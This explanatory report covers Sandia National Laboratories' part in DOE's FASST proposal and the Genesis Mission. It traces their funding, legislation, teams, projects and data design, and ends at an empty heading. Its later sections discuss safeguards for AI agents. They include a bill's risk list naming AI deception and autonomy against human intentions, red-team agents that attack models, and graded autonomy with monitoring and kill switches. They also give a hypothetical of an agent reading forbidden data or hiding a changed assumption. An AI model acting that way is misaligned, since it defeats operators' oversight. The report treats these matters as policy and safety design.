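# Sandia National Laboratories in the FASST initiative and the Genesis Mission

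## What were FASST and the Genesis Mission, and how are they related?

FASST and the Genesis Mission are US government plans to build artificial intelligence (AI) for science and national security at the Department of Energy's (DOE) national laboratories. The Biden administration proposed FASST, short for Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, in May 2024, but Congress never passed the bill that would have authorised it. President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It is still running and covers much of what FASST proposed. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers nuclear weapons, is one of the 17 laboratories that both plans rely on.

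### The department and its laboratories

DOE sets energy policy, funds a large share of American research in the physical sciences and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It owns the 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) list more than 40,000 scientific and engineering staff at the laboratories. They also list 34 user facilities, which are large instruments such as X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside researchers can apply to use.

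The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, is responsible for the warheads. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, and NNSA has since depended on laboratory experiments and computer simulation to judge whether ageing weapons still work. This work, the Stockpile Stewardship Program, is the main reason the weapons laboratories have bought some of the world's largest computers for decades.

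NNSA sponsors three laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive. Sandia, with main sites in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and Livermore, California, engineers most of the weapon's other parts, including the arming and firing systems and the safety devices, and makes all the parts work together. A Honeywell subsidiary, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, runs the laboratory under contract to NNSA.

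### FASST

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a foundation model (a large AI model trained on broad data, then adapted to many tasks) that worked like ChatGPT but "speaks physics and chemistry", Axios reported in *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*.

DOE based its case for FASST first on its existing supercomputers (including Frontier, then the fastest in the world), its decades of experimental data, and the scientists who understood both. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, added that FASST would take on problems that private companies would not or could not pay for, chiefly in national security and basic discovery. As a proof of concept, DOE pointed to a battery material, designed with Microsoft, that uses 70% less lithium. One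 material is weak evidence for a programme across 17 laboratories, but it did show the kind of search that DOE hoped to speed up.

In July the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave the aim as "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", for the public good. The plan had four pillars, which the Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski set out in *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024):

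- **Data:** collect and clean the output of DOE's instruments and simulations so that developers can train AI on it.
- **Computing:** build energy-efficient AI supercomputers, both classified and unclassified, and testbeds for new hardware and software.
- **Models:** train, test and validate foundation models for science and national security.
- **Applications:** adapt those models to particular problems in science, energy and security.

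Each pillar depends on the one before it. A laboratory needs machine-readable files to train a physics model, and a grid operator has little use for a general physics model until someone adapts it to the grid.

The president's budget request included $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that this was a starting point and that the plan would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years. A former congressional staffer said the laboratories had discussed sums on that scale in briefings the year before. Kaushik also saw a security problem in the design, because an adversary would have a single target to attack if DOE alone held the models trained on classified data.

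FASST never got far beyond the planning stage. In September 2024, four months after the announcement, the Department of Energy (2024) still described it in slides as "a proposed initiative" and invited public comment until 11 November.

### The bill that would have authorised it

Senators Joe Manchin, an independent who chaired the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) on 10 July 2024. The bill would have given DOE 180 days to set up FASST as a central AI programme. Laboratories would have competed to host at least eight AI research centres, each with a goal to reach within seven years. DOE would also have had to hire and train at least 500 new researchers and run a programme to assess the risks of AI.

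The bill as introduced would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, $12 billion in all, with at least $30 million a year for each centre. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in separate laws, because an authorisation only permits spending.

The committee approved the bill on 19 November 2024 with an amendment that replaced its whole text, as the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) shows. Manchin reported the new version to the full Senate two days later. It kept FASST and the eight centres but dropped the $2.4 billion and the guaranteed minimum for each centre, and it named no sum for FASST. The only money it authorised was in a new section on vetting foreign visitors to the laboratories. Some summaries still attach $2.4 billion a year to the bill because they follow the text as introduced. One is AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry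 in a Georgetown University database of AI legislation.

S. 4664 went no further than committee approval. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which tracks science legislation, lists that approval as the last action on its page *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so web pages that describe it as pending are wrong. A separate House bill with almost the same name also lapsed, and AIP's page *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024) lists no action after the House science committee approved it on 25 September 2024.

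DOE could do AI research without S. 4664, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 had already required it to run an AI research programme. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9461*, an unofficial copy of the provision, lists authorised sums that rise from $200 million in 2021 to $262 million in 2025. The five years total about $1.15 billion, less than half of what S. 4664 as introduced would have authorised in a single year. Without the bill, FASST lacked that scale and a mandate from Congress to exist as a central programme.

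### Executive Order 14363

Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and from which DOE's laboratories descend. The mission's central idea is to use the federal government's scientific datasets to train foundation models and to create AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own. These agents would test hypotheses and automate research.

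The Secretary of Energy is responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, directs it, according to McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. His coordinating role was limited at first. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, a legal commentary, noted that only DOE had specific tasks and called the coordination between agencies "more aspirational". Coordination has since become more concrete. More than 15 agencies were participating by July 2026, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

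DOE's main task is to build and operate the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), a shared system with six components:

1. computing, from laboratory supercomputers to secure cloud systems;
2. AI frameworks for modelling and analysis, including agents that explore designs, evaluate experimental results and automate workflows;
3. computational tools for prediction, simulation and design;
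4. foundation models for particular scientific fields;
5. secure access to federal, proprietary and open datasets, and to synthetic data that DOE's computers generate;
6. experimental and production tools for autonomous or AI-assisted experiments and manufacturing.

The order also sets several deadlines, including one for a list of at least 20 problems for the Platform to work on, called the National Challenges. These must span priority domains that include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and semiconductors and microelectronics. Nuclear weapons are not among these six domains, but the order's opening section covers the weapons complex by listing "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources that the mission will combine.

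### The money behind the order

Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that a president cannot create funding or new legal authority by executive order. Trump's order commits no money, and its main provisions apply only "subject to available appropriations". The mission therefore began with the funding and authority Congress had already provided.

The clearest source of funding was the reconciliation law of July 2025, a large budget act that the Senate could pass by simple majority. Its section on AI, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), gave DOE $150 million, available until 30 September 2026. The laboratories were to work with industry to clean and structure DOE's scientific data for AI, and DOE was to start "seed efforts" towards self-improving AI models for science and engineering, a term that the section leaves undefined. DOE would then offer the models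 to researchers through an "American science cloud". The law also gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its missions with AI, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025).

The two sums total $265 million. The Genesis Mission therefore started with less new money than the $455 million the Biden administration had sought in a single budget request for FASST's first step.

DOE was already working on section 50404 when Trump signed the order. Eleven days earlier, its *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) had asked for advice on a public-private consortium to curate laboratory data. On 10 December, its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced more than $320 million in awards, funded by the reconciliation law and other DOE appropriations. The two leading projects, the American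 Science Cloud and the Transformational AI Models Consortium, take their names from section 50404. Part of what DOE announced as Genesis spending was older work under a new name. Zhang found that DOE had first opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

### What carried over and what changed

In *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, Hendrix notes that the Genesis Mission resembles FASST because both plans coordinate the laboratories and their supercomputers and bring scattered datasets together. Comparing the order with the text of S. 4664, the most detailed description of FASST, shows how much the two plans overlap.

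| | FASST (S. 4664) | Genesis Mission (Order 14363) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | DOE's classified and unclassified data, plus critical outside datasets | Federal, proprietary, open and synthetic data |
| Computing | New energy-efficient AI hardware at the laboratories | Laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud systems |
| Models | Foundation models for science, energy and national security | Foundation models for each scientific field |
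| Applications | Models adapted to pressing problems | At least 20 National Challenges |
| Automated laboratories | One item in a list of seven shared resources | One of the Platform's six components |
| Organisation | At least eight centres, at laboratories chosen by competition | One integrated Platform |

The first four rows nearly match. On its website for the mission, the Department of Energy also promises "the world's most powerful scientific platform", a slogan nearly identical to the line in the 2024 roadmap.

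The larger change is how much of the research AI is supposed to do. FASST was mostly a plan to make models for scientists to use, while under the order, agents and robotic laboratories carry out parts of the scientific work themselves. S. 4664 did mention self-driving laboratories, but the word "autonomously" appears only once in the bill, in a list of risks for DOE to study.

The stated purpose also changed. DOE presented FASST as a way to harness AI for the public good and to find affordable, clean energy technologies. Trump's order opens with "a race for global technology dominance". DOE's launch release, which NETL reposted as *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, refers to energy dominance and sets a target that FASST never had, to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. The words "safe" and "trustworthy",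 which recur throughout the FASST documents, do not appear in the order. The order also omits the bill's instruction to recruit from underrepresented groups, although it does provide for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships.

### Where the National Challenges came from

The Department of Energy (DOE) published 26 National Challenges on 12 February 2026. Each entry in DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* pairs a problem with an AI approach. The entry on buildings, for instance, lists slow permitting and faulty controls as problems and proposes automated design and faster permits. Some challenges have numerical targets. For the power grid, the target is to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster, according to slides in DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

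The list of challenges may predate the Genesis Mission. *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a 2026 presentation from Lawrence Livermore (LLNL), traces it to late 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and FASST was DOE's plan. By this account, DOE's science, energy, nuclear security and intelligence offices gathered 134 submissions for "AI Lighthouse" challenges. A first review cut these to 33, including nine from NNSA, and merging overlapping ones in fields such as biotechnology and materials left 26.

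If that is right, the problems that the Genesis Mission set out to solve were largely chosen under the previous administration. But the evidence is weak. The slide cites a file archive recovered from someone's computer, and a title page in the same set credits a "Hermes Agent", apparently an AI tool. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) confirms the name "lighthouse challenges" and the final 26. The figures of 134 and 33 come only from the Livermore slide.

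The number fell further, to 21 topics, in DOE's 2026 call for grant applications. DOE's slides suggest that this drop reflects a division of labour rather than more cuts. Seventeen of the topics are in science and energy, and the other four are needs of the Platform, such as cybersecurity. NNSA is handling the security-focused challenges through a separate mechanism. The call omits the protection of nuclear materials from proliferation, which IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* gives as an example of the 26 challenges. Work of that kind falls to NNSA, and so to laboratories like Sandia.

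## What work were the laboratories, and Sandia in particular, given?

Sandia described its part in FASST within a month of the announcement. On 4 June 2024 Jennifer Gaudioso, who directs the laboratory's Center for Computing Research, testified to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. In her written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), she listed three tasks that DOE and NNSA had outlined for the national laboratories:

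- develop AI models for pressing problems in science and national security, which included training, testing and validating large foundation models;
- work with private companies to develop and build the next generation of AI platforms;
- make tools to collect, generate, clean and share training data safely.

These tasks were for the laboratories as a group. Gaudioso used Sandia as an example of what they could contribute but did not name a FASST task, budget or deadline for Sandia alone.

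She did explain how Sandia chooses its own AI research. The laboratory asks whether it has, or could have, technical strength in an area, whether NNSA or another agency strongly needs the work, and whether industry is unlikely to supply the tool. A chatbot for office work would fail the last test because many companies sell one. A model that predicts how a warhead component ages would probably pass all three. Sandia engineers such components, NNSA has to know their condition, and few companies have the data or a reason to build the model.

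Some of this research was already under way. Gaudioso's examples included MALA, a machine-learning tool that speeds up calculations of material properties. Sandia developed it with a German research centre and made it freely available.

### The New Mexico AI Consortium

Gaudioso also told the committee that Sandia, Los Alamos and four of the state's universities and colleges were "finalizing" a New Mexico AI Consortium. She described it as a large effort involving joint research, workforce training, industrial partners, and investment in supercomputing and data storage.

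The consortium launched on 2 December 2024 with seven founding members, as Bowling reported in *Institutions around the state unite to create New Mexico AI Consortium* (2024). They were the six institutions Gaudioso had named and the New Mexico Consortium, a non-profit research organisation, and none was a company. All the members signed a memorandum of understanding and held their first meeting on 16 December, according to New Mexico Tech (2024).

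In April 2025 the consortium named three doctoral students as its first AI Scholars, with $25,000 each, according to Bowling's *NM AI Consortium announces its first class of AI Scholars* (2025). In March 2026 it held its third networking evening in Albuquerque, and Sandia provided the refreshments. The invitation, University of New Mexico's *Join us for the 3rd NMAIC* (2026), advertised "No agenda, no slides". The consortium has outlasted FASST, but its known activities since the launch are a small part of what Gaudioso described. At the launch the members planned to rely on the two laboratories' computing power, and they have not mentioned a new shared facility in later announcements.

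### The five Genesis teams

The Genesis Mission gave laboratory staff more specific jobs. DOE divides the technical work among five teams, which draw on all 17 laboratories. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026), a set of slides for a DOE data conference in May, lists the teams' leaders. Sandia staff co-lead three of the five teams.

| Team | Job | Co-lead from Sandia |
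|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Provides the computers, cloud services and software on which models and agents run | Siva Rajamanickam |
| Data | Cleans, documents and connects DOE and NNSA data | Dana Grisham |
| Models | Builds and adapts AI models and agents | None |
| National Challenges | Applies the Platform to the listed problems | Kevin Dixon |
| Partnerships | Brings in companies, universities and other agencies | None |

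Rajamanickam co-leads infrastructure with a colleague from Oak Ridge, and Grisham co-leads data with one from Lawrence Berkeley. Dixon is one of four leads for the National Challenges. Like Sandia, Los Alamos supplies three of the 12 team leads, and the mission's technical director, Brian Spears, comes from Lawrence Livermore. Together, the three weapons laboratories hold half of the team lead posts and the top technical post, although most of the topics open to grant applicants are in science and energy.

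The infrastructure team has the most concrete engineering targets. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes plans for hundreds of agents working on long scientific tasks at the same time. The models behind them would process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) per minute. The system must also run on open, restricted and classified networks.

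The models team's agents will run on the best reasoning models from American companies, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*. The laboratories will tune these models and add specialised ones trained on their own simulations and experiments. This fits Sandia's rule of leaving to industry what industry will supply. It also makes the Platform depend on commercial models more than Gaudioso's list of tasks suggested. However, the infrastructure team is preparing to train the laboratories' own scientific models with up to a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns.

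The National Challenges team gives the other teams problems to work on. DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) describes these problems as "stress tests" for the Platform, so a project on the power grid, for example, also tests the shared system. The partnerships team handles outside organisations. According to DOE's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026), a rotating council of six people judges proposed partnerships on technical grounds, and the team gives partners standard ways to connect their own data, models and computers.

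### How the parts combine in one workflow

One of Grisham's diagrams names the teams' components and shows how they would work together. To illustrate with an example that is not in the diagram, suppose a scientist wants a metal alloy for the inner wall of a fusion reactor.

1. The scientist types the request into a user interface.
2. A knowledge agent finds relevant papers and old test results. A hypothesis agent uses them to propose alloys.
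3. An inverse-design agent works backwards from the properties the scientist wants to a suitable design. Another agent sets up a simulation of it, which a supercomputer runs.
4. An experiment-design agent plans tests of the most promising alloys, and a further agent directs a robotic laboratory that carries them out.
5. An analysis agent compares the measurements with the simulation. It then reports to the scientist or starts another round.

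The data team supplies the data that the knowledge agent searches, the models team supplies the agents, and the infrastructure team connects them to the supercomputer and the robots. The language models behind the agents run in a commercial cloud or on a laboratory's own machines.

Grisham's slides give an expected speedup of 10 to 100 times for research in priority fields, but no measurement to support the figure. Mistakes can also pass along the chain. If the knowledge agent retrieves a wrong melting point, every later step may build on it. According to the slides, humans will stay in control, but the diagram shows no step that requires a person's approval.

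Dixon was more cautious in an interview for the Albuquerque Journal article *Sandia Labs is 'well positioned' for Trump's Genesis Mission*. He said AI "can't solve it for you" but can help design experiments so that people spend less time on "unfruitful paths".

### The federated data design

The agents' usefulness is limited by the data they can reach, and DOE's data are scattered across laboratories, weapons plants and user facilities with different rules. Grisham's team plans a federated design rather than one central store. Each group keeps and maintains its own data and decides who may use them, and the Platform adds a common way to find and request them.

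A group that wants to take part registers its collection and accepts a "data contract" that sets the requirements for joining. It then documents the data in up to three layers. A catalogue entry contains structured facts that software can search. A data card describes the background, the file structure and the method of collection. The fullest layer is the datasheet, which people write for the most important published datasets. It covers the data's limitations and things that specialists know but don't usually write down. For example, an AI model can be badly misled by temperature readings if nobody has recorded that one sensor drifted for a month.

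An agent would search the catalogue for a dataset and request it through a shared gateway, and the owner's access rules would still apply. The data team also plans to record where each dataset came from and keep auditable records, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*. Grisham's slides divide the system into green, yellow and red security zones, which probably correspond to the open, restricted and classified networks that the infrastructure team must serve.

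The Platform could also store every "thought" and response its agents produce, so that developers can correct the agents and improve the models. Those records would add to the data that needs protection.

According to Grisham, the laboratories still need agreements on the use of data, both with outside partners and with one another, and shared standards for security and risk assessment. They also need to modernise large amounts of old data and train many staff.

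Two of the problems on the list come from the agents and from federation. DOE has to decide whether an agent may see everything its user may see. A scientist with access to 50 datasets might open three in a week, while an agent could read all 50 in minutes. That makes the mosaic effect more likely, in which harmless pieces of information reveal a secret when combined. For instance, delivery dates, staff rosters and orders for one material might each be unclassified, but together they could show how fast a plant makes a weapon part. Access rules that each owner sets separately cannot easily prevent this, because no single owner sees the combination.

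In July 2026 the laboratories demonstrated a single sign-on that lets a user from any partner institution enter the Platform, FedScoop reported. The sign-on identifies the user but does not determine what that user's agents may combine, which is a harder problem.

### Sandia's 23 projects

Sandia's role in the research itself became clearer on 22 July 2026, when DOE announced its first large group of Genesis grants. The laboratory will lead six projects and contribute to 17 others, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Its own six are all Phase I awards, which pay for a short test of whether an approach is promising:

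- **Agent Bayes**, led by Tommie Catanach, will help scientists to design experiments and test theories against evidence.
- **Fusion materials**, led by Mary Alice Cusentino, will use digital twins (computer models that track a real object) to develop reactor materials that withstand heat, radiation and stress.
- **Critical minerals**, led by Guangping Xu, will combine drilling, geophysical and chemical data to map deposits while the drill is still running.
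- **Flow physics**, led by Jackie Chen, will build a reusable foundation model for wind, combustion and airborne particles that also estimates its own uncertainty.
- **Clouds**, led by Lekha Patel, will use generative AI to improve how models represent the effect of airborne particles on clouds and rain.
- **MIRACLE-AI**, led by Umakant Mishra, will model the biological, chemical and water processes that affect geothermal and other underground energy systems.

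A Phase I team receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, according to Rock-Torcivia's *Inside the Genesis Mission's first cohort* (2026). At those rates, Sandia's six projects would receive $3 million to $4.5 million in total, some of which goes to partners such as the University of Texas at Austin, which is working on the fusion project. Six is close to the average for a DOE laboratory. The department and its laboratories lead 87 of the 278 projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*, or about five per laboratory.

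Of the 17 projects that other institutions lead, 16 are also in Phase I. They cover fields including materials, water, synthetic biology, quantum science and the power grid. In one, a Texas team is working with Sandia to design proteins that extract rare-earth elements from ore and recycled material, according to UT Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding*.

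The remaining project, Prometheus, is a Phase II award, the kind that funds big efforts by several institutions. It is worth $60 million over three years if Congress provides the money. That averages $20 million a year, over four times the most that Sandia's own six projects can receive together. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project's 32 partners, who will use AI to help design, license, build and operate nuclear reactors. They aim to halve both development times and operating costs. Sandia will contribute test beds for nuclear safety and security, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026), which does not give Sandia's share of the money.

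Sandia's announcement named Gaudioso as the laboratory's Genesis Mission programme manager. In January 2026 the Albuquerque Journal had described Dixon as the leader of Sandia's part in the mission. Sandia did not say in the announcement whether Gaudioso took over from Dixon or the two jobs differ. Dixon was still a co-lead of the National Challenges team in May.

### Agent Bayes

Agent Bayes is named after Bayesian methods, which are rules for changing how strongly one believes a theory as evidence arrives. For example, engineers might suspect that a batch of electronic parts is defective. In a defective batch, 30% of the parts should fail a heat test, compared with 10% in a normal batch. From past experience, the engineers estimate a 20% chance that the batch is defective, or odds of 1 to 4.

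The engineers test one part and it fails. They update the odds with this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if defective ÷ chance of the result if normal)

A failure is three times as likely in a defective batch (30% ÷ 10%), so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4. The chance of a defective batch is now 3 in 7, or 43%. If a second part fails, the odds become 9:4 and the chance rises to 69%. If the second part passes instead, the chance falls only to 37%, because most parts pass in either case.

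The same arithmetic helps the engineers choose experiments. If 30% of defective parts and 28% of normal parts fail a different test, its result would hardly change the odds, so the engineers should spend their money on the heat test.

Real problems are harder because the scientist isn't given the 30% and the 10%. Those figures usually come from simulations with uncertain inputs, so the scientist has to average over all the plausible values. A mistake at this stage can ruin the result. For example, if normal parts also fail 30% of the time, two failures are not evidence of a defective batch, and the chance of one should have stayed at 20%.

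For this reason, Catanach told Rock-Torcivia, scientists often need a statistician's help. Probabilistic programming languages already automate part of the work. The user writes down a statistical model and the software does the updating, but these languages take expertise to use. Agent Bayes is meant to work at a level above them, helping scientists reason through the decisions.

To win a Phase II award, the team has to show that Agent Bayes does better than both a simple AI system without the team's methods and a probabilistic programming language with its default settings. The simple AI system will become harder to beat if general-purpose models keep improving. Catanach, who is used to three-year projects, said that nine months would be challenging. The work will run until at least April 2027.

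### Weapons work and special hardware

None of Sandia's six projects is openly about nuclear weapons. DOE includes stockpile safety and reliability among the aims of the National Challenges, but much less is public about the security challenges, which NNSA handles separately. In January 2026, Dixon's team was sending DOE results every quarter, and the amount of DOE funding Sandia received was undisclosed.

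In Sandia Lab News' *DOE launches Genesis Mission to transform American science and innovation*, Sandia lists stockpile surveillance and agile manufacturing among its uses of AI. Surveillance means taking sample weapons apart and testing them for signs of ageing. The article also mentions "deterrence on demand" without defining it, and gives no methods or results for any of this work.

The article also names two unusual computers. One is Hala Point, which Sandia received from Intel in 2024. It is a neuromorphic machine, meaning its circuits imitate how brain cells signal to one another. According to Gaudioso's testimony, it has 1.15 billion artificial neurons in a box about the size of a microwave oven. Such circuits do most of their work only when a signal arrives, so they can use much less energy than ordinary chips on suitable problems.

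The other machine, the Kingfisher cluster, uses chips from the American company Cerebras. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many processors, but Cerebras makes one processor from the whole wafer, so data can move between its parts without leaving the chip. Gaudioso testified that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore were exploring this technology for the simulations that support the nuclear stockpile. Sandia Lab News gives no figures for Kingfisher's size or speed. Sandia's work with Intel and Cerebras began before the Genesis Mission, and its July announcement does not connect either machine to the 23 projects.

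## What do the plans promise about AI safety and evaluation?

The documents behind FASST and the Genesis Mission use "safety" and related words for three different aims:

- **Reliable science:** the AI gives correct results, and scientists can tell when it doesn't.
- **Security:** nobody can steal or tamper with the data and the models.
- **Prevention of harm:** a capable AI does not help someone build a weapon, deceive its operators or act against their wishes.

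A system can meet one aim and fail another. For example, a model that designs proteins might be accurate and run on a well-guarded network, yet still help an authorised user to design a toxin. The plans cover the three aims unevenly:

| | Reliable science | Security | Prevention of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASST and S. 4664 | Research on reliability; testbeds | Protection of classified data; trusted suppliers | A programme to evaluate risks such as weapons help and deception |
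| Order 14363 | Records of where data came from | Classification, cybersecurity, vetting and data access | Nothing specific |
| Genesis teams, April 2026 | Tests of robustness, generalisability and scientific validity | Protection of data and models at each classification level | Tests of "safety", undefined |

### FASST and the Senate bill

The Department of Energy gave safety as one reason to build large models itself. When it announced the FASST roadmap, it promised "insight into properties of AI systems at scale". One such property is emergent behaviour, in which a model can do tasks its developers never trained it to do. The Argonne computer scientist Rick Stevens (2024) listed emergent behaviour as a feature of large models in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides arguing for FASST.

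A model with a trillion parameters might be able to plan a chemical synthesis when one with ten billion cannot. Outsiders who see only the finished large model may learn of the ability when a user stumbles on it. A laboratory that trains models of several sizes can test each one, find where the ability appears and try to predict what a larger model will do. But new abilities still surprise AI companies, even though they have full access to their own models. DOE's announcement described no experiment that would predict such abilities better.

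Stevens also argued that the government could not regulate AI without experts independent of the industry, and that DOE could be a "trusted neutral party". DOE does not sell chatbots, and its staff already work with weapons secrets. But it is not disinterested, because FASST would have made it a developer of large models and a partner of AI companies, and the Genesis Mission's agents run on those companies' models. In the same slides, Stevens complained that the government had concentrated on reducing AI risks instead of investing to gain an advantage.

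S. 4664, which lapsed in January 2025, was more specific. The version approved by the Senate committee would have given DOE three years to set up research on AI risks, reliability, cybersecurity and alignment. The bill defined alignment as research that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions".

A separate AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program would have drawn up a list of risks, starting with an AI system's potential to:

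1. produce information at a given classification level;
2. help to produce nuclear weapons information;
3. help to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other threats;
4. help to create malware and other cyber threats;
5. undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
6. deceive a person or computer system, or work against an operator's goals;
7. act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions;
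8. expose data to malicious hackers;
9. create other emerging or unforeseen risks.

The committee added the last two items on the list. Most of the items concern preventing harm, and the eighth concerns security. The list does not include scientific error, although the research programme would have covered reliability.

The Secretary of Energy would have run the risk programme, in consultation with the heads of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA). The section on the programme assigned no role to any laboratory, including Sandia. It also did not specify which models DOE would test, how it would test them, or what score would count as dangerous. It would not have required companies to hand over their models.

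### What the Genesis order requires

Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, sets detailed security rules. DOE must run the Platform under the government's classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards. It must also set "uniform and stringent" rules for non-government collaborators' access to data, including compliance with privacy and export-control law. Users must meet "the highest standards of vetting and authorization". A university chemist might therefore need DOE's approval to use a model, and could not pass export-controlled data to a colleague abroad.

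The order does not require safety tests of models, such as checking whether a model gives dangerous help. Its section 6, "Evaluation and Reporting", covers evaluation of the mission's progress. DOE must report each year on the Platform's status, its integration across laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships, and any further authority or support it needs.

A generative AI policy that DOE (2025) issued in December may fill part of the gap. It exempts most research but covers the development of applications "such as the Genesis Mission". It also excludes generative AI that is part of a national security system, so it may not cover some of Sandia's weapons work.

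### How the Genesis teams plan to test models

The models team made a direct commitment in April 2026. Its Department of Energy fact sheet promises open tools and benchmarks to test each model for four qualities:

- **Robustness:** the model still works when its input is noisy or slightly wrong.
- **Generalisability:** it works on cases unlike its training data, such as a new kind of alloy.
- **Scientific validity:** its results fit experiments and known physical laws.
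- **Safety:** the fact sheet does not define this.

The first three all belong to reliable science. The fourth could refer to any of the three aims.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, is building many of the tools. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*, by ModCon's deputy director, Court Corley (2026), describes separate groups for safety and evaluation. The safety group, led by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is developing AI agents that inspect other models. One agent compiles a dossier from a model's code, parameters and sample outputs. Others then estimate the model's uncertainty, explain its behaviour, and attack or defend it to find weaknesses. Developers can run these checks on a laptop or automatically whenever they change the code.

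The safety group says its methods should "guarantee safety and security". Such tests cannot guarantee this, because a failed attack does not prove that every attack will fail. The group's slides also list no test of whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

The evaluation group, led by Lawrence Berkeley, has a shared system that runs a model on a set of tasks, records its scores and errors, and posts the results on a leaderboard. Human experts are also to review the results. The group's stated aims include reproducibility and the first three qualities on the models team's list, but not safety. Corley lists no Sandia staff in either group.

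### Four levels of autonomy for agents

AI agents need further checks because they take actions as well as answer questions. A Genesis working meeting on agents made six recommendations, which appear in the LLNL presentation. The main one is to match an agent's autonomy to the risk of its task, using four levels. The recommendations are for people who build agents and are not binding.

| Level | Typical work | Minimum safeguards |
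|---|---|---|
| 1. Exploratory analysis | Literature searches, coding help, hypotheses | Activity log, spending cap, list of permitted tools; human review is optional |
| 2. Supervised workflow | Simulations or analysis in several steps, with an uncertain path | Review of the plan, checkpoints, saved progress, approval for costly steps |
| 3. Validated repeatable workflow | Repeated analysis, data curation, benchmarks | Fixed steps and software versions, repeat tests, signed outputs |
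| 4. Facility or safety-relevant work | Instruments, physical systems, scarce or costly resources | Fixed protocol, fewest possible permissions, independent monitoring, kill switch |

In an invented example, engineers heat samples of a new alloy in a furnace to see when they crack. At level 1, an agent reads earlier papers and suggests temperatures. At level 2, it simulates the test after an engineer reviews its plan and approves any expensive runs. At level 3, it measures the cracks in every sample by the same method. The engineers rerun old samples after each software update to check that the results haven't changed.

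At level 4, the agent runs the furnace through a fixed sequence of temperatures and cannot change any other equipment. Operators monitor the temperature with a separate thermometer and can shut the furnace down. The agent has less freedom here than at level 2, where it can choose its own path, so the levels are better understood as a scale of how much damage a mistake could do.

The meeting advised builders to start at the lowest useful level and move up only when tests and experience justify it. Every serious run would produce an Agent Run Record to supply that evidence, listing the task and its limits, the model and software versions, the agent's plans, every use of a tool, human approvals and corrections, and the final verdict on the result.

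Evaluators would use the record to judge the process as well as the answer. In the furnace example, an agent might report the right cracking temperature after reading data it had no permission to see, or recover from a failed simulation by changing an assumption without telling anyone. A test of the final answer would miss both faults, so participants at the meeting proposed also scoring whether a run is reproducible and worth its cost, and whether the agent obeys its limits, uses tools properly and recovers honestly from failure. Corley reported process errors at ModCon's hackathons in early 2026, where agents confused stalled computing jobs with running ones.

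Operators of large instruments face the same problem, and about 100 people from eight DOE facilities and two allied ones attended a workshop on it. The workshop's report, *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (2026), explores ways to use agents while preserving safety and accountability.

### DOE's guidance to users

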